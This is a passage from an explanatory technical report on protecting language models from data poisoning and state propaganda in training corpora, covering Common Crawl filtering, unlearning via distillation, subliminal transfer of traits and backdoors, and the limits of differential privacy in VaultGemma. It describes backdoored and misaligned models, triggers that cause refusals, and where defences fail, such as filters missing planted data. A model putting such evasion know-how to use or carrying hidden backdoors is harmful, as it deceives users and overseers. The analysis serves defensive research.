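Most of these answers are weak evidence about training data, because the chatbots in NPR's test and the models in GDI's could all search the web and so could repeat a page that had never been in their corpus. Whether a claim came from search or from training affects the remedy, since a company can block a site from its chatbot's search results at once but can't so easily remove what a model has learned.

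*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for the network in training data. It found about 40,000 archived pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. At 1,000 tokens a page, 40,000 pages would be 0.0002% of a 20-trillion-token corpus. That share is far below the 0.1% at which Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs, but the number of pages is 160 times the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. It is still unknown which comparison is more relevant to propaganda. DFRLab cites the 250-document study as if it applied to a model's answers in general, which the experiments don't show.

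Developers also filter Common Crawl, so a page in it may never reach a model. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles. The model completed one article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce text from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them. Most Pravda articles are too recent for this model, so the test couldn't show whether any model had learned from them.

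There is better evidence that openly published state media affects models through training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less press freedom. The cross-country comparison is only a correlation, so the team also studied Chinese state media in detail. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the study did. This influence comes from a large volume of ordinary state news, so it isn't evidence that the Pravda network has succeeded.

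### Filters, duplicates and sources

The hypothetical filter with 95% recall missed 50,000 of a million harmful documents, which is 200 times the 250 in the poisoning study. But most of those 50,000 would be unrelated, and a backdoor requires documents that all train the model in the same behavior. A filter also doesn't have to find every planted document. If it removed 150 of the 250, 100 would remain, which was too few to work reliably in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

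A filter that catches 95% of abusive text may catch almost none of the planted text, which can look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 planted examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most found none of the planted examples, and the best missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that planted fine-tuning data can survive defences that examine the dataset as a whole.

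*TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with collections of captioned images. It looks for patterns shared by groups of examples, since planted examples must have a combined effect to change a model. It suppressed many kinds of attack without information about how much of the data was planted, but it also removed harmless examples from collections with no planted examples.

Deduplication removes repeated text without having to recognize it as harmful, so if an attacker plants one text 250 times, only one copy remains. It should be fairly effective against articles that the Pravda network republishes unchanged, and it would reduce the 17 copies of the RT article to one. But it misses translations and reworded copies, and the network relies heavily on machine translation. It also keeps one copy of each false article, so it mainly prevents a claim from gaining weight through repetition.

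A source check removes text based on who published it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data excludes sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and other known sources of disinformation. This takes little effort and avoids having to judge each article, but the list goes out of date. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports NewsGuard's warning that the network keeps adding domains and that the same claims appear on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that link to Pravda pages, so a claim can also reach a corpus through a site that developers would not block.

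In GDI's test of a blocklist for live search, Claude's searches returned blocklisted sites for 30 of 34 questions without the list and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before (10 and 13 of the 34 answers), although GDI considers these numbers too small to show a difference.

A provenance record states where each document came from, when the crawler copied it and which version of the file the developer used. If a propaganda network comes to light after training, the developer can use these records to count how many of its pages were in the training data, test the model on the subjects they covered and leave those pages out next time. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) shows that such source checks can work at scale: it matched FineWeb's pages to a database of state-run outlets and found 118 million articles.

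Records can also reveal tampering. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after someone compiles the list. Carlini and colleagues supplied software that checks whether a downloaded file still matches the original. They also suggested delaying new content before it enters a dataset, which gives a site's moderators time to undo malicious edits.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the planted text before the developer inspects the corpus and the model. This advantage depends on the developer having kept the corpus and its records, and on someone noticing a problem. Someone is unlikely to notice a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears. Differential privacy and voting among teacher models are meant to limit the influence of planted text that nobody has found.

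## Distilling a cleaned model into a new one

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered text may not want to pay to retrain it on filtered data. Unlearning is much cheaper, but fine-tuning quickly undoes it. Distillation might make the unlearning last. The developer suppresses the harmful knowledge in the existing model (the teacher), then trains a new model (the student) to imitate it. This has worked well in very small models. But the student can pick up unintended traits from the teacher, and filtering the student's training text doesn't reliably prevent that.

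### Three meanings of distillation

In its original sense, distillation trains a student to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token. The training program usually does this by reducing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{v} P_T(v)\,\ln\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

where $P_T(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. In this invented example, the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The largest country in Africa is":

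| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.50) = 0.236 |
| Sudan | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.25) = −0.045 |
| Nigeria | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.25) = −0.092 |

The total is 0.099. Training lowers it by moving the student's probability from Sudan and Nigeria to Algeria.

Developers also use "distillation" to mean training a student on text that the teacher wrote, which researchers call sequence distillation. If the teacher writes "Algeria", the student learns only that this token came next. It would need many samples to learn that the teacher gives Sudan a 20% chance, which it would learn at once by matching the teacher's probabilities. But sequence distillation doesn't require access to those probabilities, so a company can do it with a competitor's chatbot. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues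 (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its reasoning to train smaller Qwen and Llama models. Training on web pages that a language model has rewritten is similar, though the aim is to improve the pages rather than copy the model.

Dataset distillation, a different technique, compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples that should train a model nearly as well. The experiments below all use a teacher model instead.

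### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, started with an ideal teacher, a model that had never seen the unwanted material. In one experiment, the unwanted skill was Korean. The original 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, while the teacher trained only on the English. In another experiment, with 300-million-parameter models, the team tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

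The team trained two students to match the teacher's probabilities on text that included the unwanted subject. One started as the original model and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher. The team then fine-tuned both students on the unwanted subject for 500 steps, using ten learning rates, and counted the result that was best for the attacker. The student that had started as the original model relearned the subject quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the teacher, which had never been trained on the subject.

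The likely reason is that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Training changes weights gradually, so it tends to stop at a nearby set that works. For the original model, that set probably still contains most of its Korean, just as unlearned models usually keep the facts they no longer show. The random model never had any Korean and learns almost none from the teacher. A developer who tested only the outputs could not tell the two students apart.

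A developer with a model that had never seen the unwanted material could release it without distilling it, so the team repeated the experiment with unlearned models as teachers. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads text on the unwanted subject. MaxEnt raised prediction error on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about the same as guessing at random from the whole vocabulary, while the error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Students that started from random weights and imitated unlearned teachers were much harder to retrain than the teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

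The quality of the teacher affects how well the student resists retraining. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher got 80% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. The teacher produced by RMU, which scrambles internal activations, got 62% and 6.8%. The RMU student was harder to retrain than its teacher but easier to retrain than the other students.

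The main advantage over filtering is that the developer has to label very little text. The labelled examples used in the unlearning step were less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The distillation step can use unlabelled text, including Korean text, because the teacher's predictions on Korean no longer contain anything useful. But this works only if the unlearning covers every kind of text on the subject. If a teacher could no longer predict virology papers but still predicted forum posts about the same methods well, the student could learn from those predictions.

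### Damaging the old model instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights takes about as many steps as training the original model did. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with a method called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO):

1. The developer unlearns the unwanted subject, for example with MaxEnt.
2. The developer copies the unlearned model and damages the copy by changing all its weights.
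3. The developer trains the damaged copy to match the undamaged model's output probabilities.

The second step uses the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\beta\,N$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $N$ for random noise like that used to start a new model. Alpha sets how much of the old model to discard, and beta sets the strength of the noise. When alpha is 0, the model doesn't change. When both are 1, the result is a completely new random model.

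Suppose a weight is 0.50, its noise is −0.20, alpha is 0.6 and beta is 0.1. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188. Almost all the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the team found that shrinking alone can be enough. The damage affects both the model's English and its hidden Korean, but the teacher's outputs help the student recover only the English.

More damage made it harder for the models to relearn what had been removed, but repairing them took more compute. For Korean, even an alpha of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and Lee and colleagues report that UNDO used 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining did. Two other methods designed to resist relearning did much worse when the fine-tuning attack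 ran for 500 steps.

The team's compute figure includes the student's training steps but not the compute used to run the teacher on the same text. Running a model on text takes about a third as much compute as training it on that text, so a teacher of the same size would raise the total to between 80% and 107% of the compute needed for retraining. The developer has also already used compute to train the original model. For a developer who is starting from scratch and has a good classifier, filtering takes less compute, since the filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the training compute.

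UNDO makes more sense when labelling the whole corpus is impractical. Unlearning before distillation is also attractive to developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to cut running costs, because unlearning a subject first would add little expense.

### From Korean to weapons-related knowledge

The team also tested UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, using Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Most unlearning methods worked poorly with WMDP's own collections of harmful and harmless documents. The team suspects that the collections differ in many ways besides subject, and that those differences affected what the methods removed. It therefore used a Gemini model to rewrite both collections as questions and answers in the same format. This suggests that a small labelled set isn't enough by itself, because its harmful and harmless examples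 also need to differ mainly in subject.

UNDO made the unlearned models harder to retrain in both subjects, but it also lowered their MMLU scores by about five points. Given this loss, it did about as well as the other methods.

These models had an alpha of only 0.25. At 0.35, MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, and at 0.6 it fell to 25%, the same as random guessing. The team had the budget to repair the models with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google had trained Gemma on. At an alpha of 0.6, the Korean and arithmetic models had needed about 35% and 20% of their original corpora, which for Gemma would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens.

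Lee and colleagues expect that a company with enough compute and the original corpus could repair a heavily damaged model. This is plausible, but the strongest results come from models with at most 300 million parameters, which were not very capable. The Korean-English model's error of 4.94 on English means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7%. Korean is also fairly easy to separate from English, whereas knowledge about dangerous pathogens overlaps with ordinary biology. A teacher that still predicts ordinary biology well might pass on more of what the developer wants to remove.

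Two papers suggest that damaging the whole model may be unnecessary. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moving a model's weights far from their original values doesn't by itself make unlearning last. It recommends changing mainly the weights that matter for the unwanted subject and avoiding those needed for everything else. UNDO treats all weights alike, which could be one reason it reduces general ability so much. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds to existing unlearning methods a component that targets less prominent parts of a model's internal representations. Models with this addition regained less of the WMDP material when attacked, and their MMLU scores stayed about the same or improved. If this holds up against longer attacks, it would be an alternative to distillation that needs less compute.

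### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlearning before distillation relies on the student learning only what the teacher's outputs reveal, but those outputs can reveal more than a reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported what they call subliminal learning, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. They told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student this way, even after filtering.

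The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved that, under this condition, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Intuitively, training a model to prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The easiest way for a student with the same starting weights to reproduce those numbers is to make a similar change to its weights, which also brings the preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers may be unrelated to owls.

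A student that starts from random weights should therefore be much safer, which fits Lee and colleagues' success with such students. UNDO with a small alpha is closer to the risky case, because the student is a lightly damaged copy of the teacher. Lee and colleagues tested whether the students relearned a known subject, so their experiments don't show whether other traits passed from teacher to student.

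Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the signal builds up by measuring how much more likely each number sequence was under the biased instructions than under neutral ones. For single examples, this measure correlated only weakly with the effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). The correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85 when they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. Each example carries so little of the trait that there may be nothing for a filter to catch. They also found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one.

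Training on more distillation data can make a student more likely to pick up a teacher's hidden traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on filtered, unrelated examples from a teacher instructed to be malicious. Students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a student of an ordinary teacher. In a related test on harmless preferences, repeating a few examples many times had less effect than using more distinct ones. A developer who tests a small sample of distillation data could therefore miss a trait that appears after training on the full set. The team also found some transfer between different families of models, so using a teacher from another family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

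### Filtering what the student learns from

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of filtering in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned teacher models on one kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, which made them misaligned. The students started from the same well-behaved model as the teachers and learned from prompts on a broad range of other subjects.

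Some students trained on text the teacher wrote, and others matched the teacher's full probabilities on that text. For both groups, the team first used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove misaligned or incoherent answers. A third group used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies the probability it assigns to each token. For Qwen3-14B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 49.8% of the time on average. The rate was 27.1% for students trained on the teacher's text, 39.7% for those that matched its probabilities, and 38.9% for those trained on-policy.

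The on-policy students never trained on text the teacher wrote, but they might occasionally have written a bad answer that the teacher then reinforced. To check this, the team had Gemini remove such answers before the students trained on them, which left 80 to 85% of the text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training.

| Model | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
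| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.6 | 36.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33.8 | 34.4 |

Filtering made almost no difference. The teacher rates every token, including those in harmless answers, so removing the harmful answers leaves most of the teacher's influence. However, the filter acted on the student's own writing, so this doesn't test how much filtering the teacher's text helps.

Changing the subject of the prompts had a much larger effect. In another test, Llama students trained on-policy on mathematics problems gave misaligned answers 24.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for those trained on the broad prompts, even though there were more than six times as many problems as broad prompts. The original model's rate was only 6.7%. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on published solutions gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, even though the teacher had written none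 of that text and a filter would have had nothing to remove from it.

Conversely, a well-behaved teacher brought misaligned students back close to the original model's level with all three kinds of training. Choosing a good teacher is therefore probably a better use of effort than cleaning up after a bad one, if the developer can tell them apart.

Filtering can itself pass information from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that its filter sometimes removed most of the work of biased AI agents but almost none of the work of ordinary agents. The choice of which prompts remained could then reveal something about the teacher to a student, even if every remaining example was harmless. This can't fully explain how students picked up the trait, because they still did so with larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

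Other defences act on the student's training instead of its data. Liu and colleagues measured how far a student moved toward a known trait during training, and penalized it for moving outside a narrow range. This cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the main task, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

Egan and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement. They fine-tuned copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for a change in the weights that was nearly the same each time. The datasets should teach different skills but all contain any hidden trait. A developer can exaggerate the shared change to see what it does to the model, then remove it if it's harmful. The method found and suppressed preferences for particular animals, with almost no loss of ability. But it always finds some shared change, even when there is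 no hidden trait, and a preference for an animal may be easier to recognize than a subtle political bias.

### Backdoors and false beliefs

Mansurov and colleagues compared how test knowledge and backdoors pass from teacher to student. They fine-tuned some teachers on questions from science tests, then distilled them into students using text unrelated to the tests. A small Qwen student trained on number sequences from such a teacher scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, compared with 47.4% when the sequences came from an ordinary teacher. On GPQA, a harder test, the difference was only 1.5 points, or three questions. Some of the improvement may come from getting better at multiple-choice questions in general rather than learning science.

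Other teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Students trained on these teachers' text refused only about 1% of requests with the trigger. But students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. Probabilities can reveal a tendency that rarely shows up in the text. These refusal rates are for the most effective of four triggers, which was made from common words such as "name" and "many".

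This is a problem for UNDO, which also trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If someone had planted a backdoor in the original corpus, the developer could remove dangerous biology from the model and still pass the backdoor on to the student. Training on the teacher's text seems safer in this respect, though the student might learn less of what the developer wants.

A student probably also inherits its teacher's false beliefs, because the KL divergence doesn't depend on whether a prediction is true. If the teacher in the example above had learned from old atlases and gave Sudan a probability of 0.70, training would push the student toward Sudan just as strongly. None of these experiments tested false beliefs directly, but students can apparently pick up what a teacher has learned about a subject even from unrelated text. A student would presumably pick up a medical myth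 more easily from text about medicine.

Anwar and colleagues suggested that distillation might remove unwanted capabilities that nobody has identified. The backdoor didn't pass through the teachers' text, which gives this some support, at least for behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary use. But Lee and colleagues had to suppress Korean before distillation removed it, and a developer can't suppress a false belief that nobody has noticed.

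### Kimi K3 and guarded teachers

Distillation from a model that refuses certain requests might accidentally produce a student without the corresponding skills. Some people have suggested that this explains the weak hacking scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and didn't produce a full exploit in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable US models produced one in an average of 20 tasks.

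The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. Kimi K3 could have learned general knowledge and programming from Fable, but not hacking.

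This is unproven. The accusation isn't evidence that the distillation took place, and the government testers don't mention distillation in their assessment. The testers also turned off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison measured abilities that an outsider may not have been able to copy. A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was generally behind. The Decoder itself reports that open models usually trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, and that these results fit the pattern.

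The weakness didn't last, whatever its cause. The model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 74.7% on the same test about three months later, despite Moonshot's filtering. The two scores may come from different test setups, but such a large gap suggests that further training can quickly supply a skill a model didn't get from its teacher.

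## VaultGemma and the limits of differential privacy

A student model can pick up a backdoor or a false belief from its teacher without the developer noticing. Differential privacy (DP), which computer scientists devised to protect personal data, limits how much any one training example can change the model, whatever the example contains. It is therefore meant to help even when nobody has found the unwanted text. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP. Google found no sign in its tests that the model had memorized its training text. But VaultGemma learned far fewer facts than similar models, and its guarantee weakens quickly when the same text appears several times.

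### The definition

Imagine training a model on a corpus $D$, and again on a corpus $D'$ that has one example more or one fewer. Training involves random choices, so each corpus could produce many different models. A training procedure $A$ satisfies $(\epsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every such pair of corpora and every set of possible models $O$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

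For example, $O$ could be all the models that complete "Karim's phone number is" with the correct number. Suppose a model trained without the page that lists the number has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this. With an epsilon of 2, adding the page can multiply that chance by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. An epsilon of 0.1 would allow a rise of only 11%, while an epsilon of 10 would allow a 22,000-fold rise. Delta is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

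The guarantee still holds if someone changes the finished model without using the training data again. Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning only suppressed, but fine-tuning a DP model can't reveal more about any single training example than the inequality allows. This makes DP attractive for open-weight models.

### One step of DP-SGD

Developers usually train with DP by using DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. One step works as follows:

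1. The training program draws a random batch of examples from the corpus.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a set limit to exactly that limit.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total.
5. It updates the model's parameters with the noisy total.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, $g_d$ for the gradient of example $d$ and $L$ for the limit,

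$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\left(\sum_{d} \frac{g_d}{\max(1, \|g_d\|/L)} + \text{noise}\right)$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the clipping limit is 1. An example with the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An example with the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays the same. Clipping reduces the first example's influence on the model from ten times the second's to twice. The noise then makes it difficult to tell whether either example was in the batch. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size.

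### DP as a defence against poisoning

The same limit should apply to an example that someone planted. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proposed DP as a defence on these grounds. They gave the attacker a cost $J$, which measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. If the attacker can change $k$ examples and delta is zero, then

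$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-k\epsilon}\,J(\text{clean})$$

An attacker therefore has to change at least $\ln(10)/\epsilon$ examples to cut the cost to a tenth. That is 24 examples when epsilon is 0.1, but only two when epsilon is 2. The team also attacked two simple kinds of DP model. The attacks worked once they changed enough examples, though the models were more resistant than the formula guarantees.

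The argument also applies to harmful text that nobody planted. If a dangerous protocol appears on only one page, a DP model should be about as likely to reproduce it as a model trained without that page, even if no classifier recognizes the page as harmful.

Tests on neural networks have been less encouraging. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, Hong and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients that point in unusual directions, which clipping and noise counteract. But Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, note that Hong's team got poor results against backdoors. They also cite Jagielski and Oprea, who argued that any protection from DP-SGD might come from settings other than the noise.

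In their own tests on image classifiers, Razmi and colleagues added a small patch to half the training pictures of one class and labelled them as another class. Without DP, the classifier got 91.2% of ordinary pictures right, and the patch caused the intended error 98.1% of the time. More noise made the backdoor less reliable and the classifier less accurate, and the trade-off depended on the training settings. If clipping provides much of the protection, as Jagielski and Oprea's argument allows, a developer could try clipping with little or no noise, which would give up the formal guarantee but might preserve more accuracy.

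There is very little evidence from language models. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies backdoors that let the creator of an open model extract the data others later use to fine-tune it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 mathematics problems. DP-SGD made the problems much harder to extract, but it used about 1.5 times as much memory and time, and the researchers considered it far from practical. This experiment tested how well DP protects fine-tuning data. There seems to be no published test of whether pretraining with DP stops planted documents from changing a language model's behavior.

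### How Google trained VaultGemma

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a training corpus of 13 trillion tokens, the same one Google used for Gemma 2 27B. Google had already filtered it to reduce unsafe text and remove some personal information. Because DP was added on top of this filtering, VaultGemma can't show how a model trained with DP on unfiltered text would behave.

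The team split long documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens and packed short ones together. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence individually, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The corpus holds about 12.7 billion sequences, so the model trained on each one about four times on average.

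To test for memorization, the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. The team counted exact matches and continuations that differed by up to 10%. It found no memorization in VaultGemma but some in every other Gemma model it tested.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with those of the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019.

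| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Factual knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma did worst, relative to Gemma 3, on TriviaQA, where it got 11.24% of the answers right and Gemma 3 got 39.75%. This makes sense because a trivia question often depends on a fact that few pages mention, whereas social reasoning draws on patterns found all over the web. Besides DP, the gap also reflects that Gemma 3 is a later model trained on a different mixture of text. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put its overall usefulness at about the level of models trained without DP five years earlier.

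### Large batches and small models

Most of the downside of DP comes from the noise. In VaultGemma's training, the noise added to each parameter's summed gradient had a typical size of 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, this produces a noise vector about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single sequence could contribute. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the batch's summed gradient. With 518,000 sequences, it can be as little as 4% of that sum's length. The real proportion is higher because gradients from different sequences partly cancel out.

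In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the best way to use compute. They trained BERT models, which predict hidden words in a passage, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise. They then estimated the best combination of model size, batch size and number of steps for a given amount of data, compute and privacy.

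For the same compute, the best model with DP is usually at least ten times smaller than the best model without it. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without. The compute saved by training a smaller model goes to larger batches. Ordinary training uses about 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb. McKenna and colleagues found that with DP, at an epsilon between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

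VaultGemma fits this pattern. Its training used about 53,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Under the ordinary rule, the same compute could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Adding compute also helps little after a certain point. With 100 million examples and an epsilon of 1, results barely improved beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. To benefit from more compute, a developer needs more data or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. VaultGemma could use an epsilon of 2 partly because its guarantee covers individual sequences rather than people, and a web corpus has many billions of sequences.

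Weakening the privacy guarantee slightly doesn't avoid the drawbacks of private training. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone working out whether a given example was in the data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at an epsilon of 1 than in ordinary training.

The experiments used small models of an older design, but the VaultGemma team adapted the method and predicted its own model's final training error to within 1%. Nobody has trained a much larger language model from scratch with DP, so it is unclear how accurate the predictions would be at that scale.

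### When the same text appears several times

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, while an attacker can plant many. To find the guarantee for a group, one can add its members to the corpus one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Each addition multiplies the allowed probability by another $e^2$ and adds another delta. For two sequences, this gives

$$\Pr[\text{with both}] \le e^2\left(e^2\,\Pr[\text{with neither}] + \delta\right) + \delta$$

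For $k$ sequences, epsilon becomes $2k$, and delta is at most

$$k \times e^{2(k-1)} \times 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$$

The last column of the table shows the highest probability an outcome could have with the group in the corpus, if its probability without the group is one in a million.

| Sequences | Epsilon | Delta | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 | 0.0007% |
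| 3 | 6 | 0.00000002 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.000002 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 0.0001 | almost 100% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.6 | almost 100% |
| 12 | 24 | 4.7 | no limit |

At seven sequences, delta is still small, but epsilon is so large that the guarantee is nearly useless. At 12 sequences, delta exceeds 1, the highest possible probability, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. With other versions of the formula, delta exceeds 1 at 11 or 13 sequences.

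A single document can form a group of seven examples, because the VaultGemma team included documents from its better sources up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate example. It used most sources fewer than three times. A document of 5,000 tokens also fills about five sequences, even if the corpus contains it only once.

The 250 planted documents that were enough to backdoor other models contained about 420,000 tokens, or at least 410 sequences. That is far more than 12, so VaultGemma's guarantee wouldn't cover such an attack.

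More careful accounting could extend the guarantee to larger groups. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, calculates a group's guarantee directly from the noise and the random sampling instead of building it up from the guarantee for one example. In one of Ganesh's test cases, a standard Google tool that builds up from one example gave an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more, a problem the direct method avoids.

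A rough calculation suggests how far the real protection might extend. Each sequence enters about four of VaultGemma's batches. Suppose every planted sequence pushed the model as hard as clipping allows, always in the same direction. In units of the clipping limit, one sequence would push the model by about 4 in total, 12 sequences by about 50, and 410 sequences by about 1,670. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction would add up to about 190, which would probably hide a dozen planted sequences but might not hide 410.

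An attack may still fail even where the guarantee doesn't hold. Real planted text wouldn't push the model so consistently in one direction, and clipping still prevents any one document from having an unusually strong effect. An attacker might need many more than 250 documents to affect a model like VaultGemma, but only an experiment would show how many.

Some evidence suggests that repetition weakens the protection in practice. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi reran Google's memorization test with about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma continued 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. DP helped, but VaultGemma's rate was much closer to those of the ordinary models than to the zero Google reported.

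The two results are compatible because Google sampled the whole corpus, where most passages are presumably much rarer. The independent test matters more for planted text, which an attacker would repeat on purpose.

### More false statements

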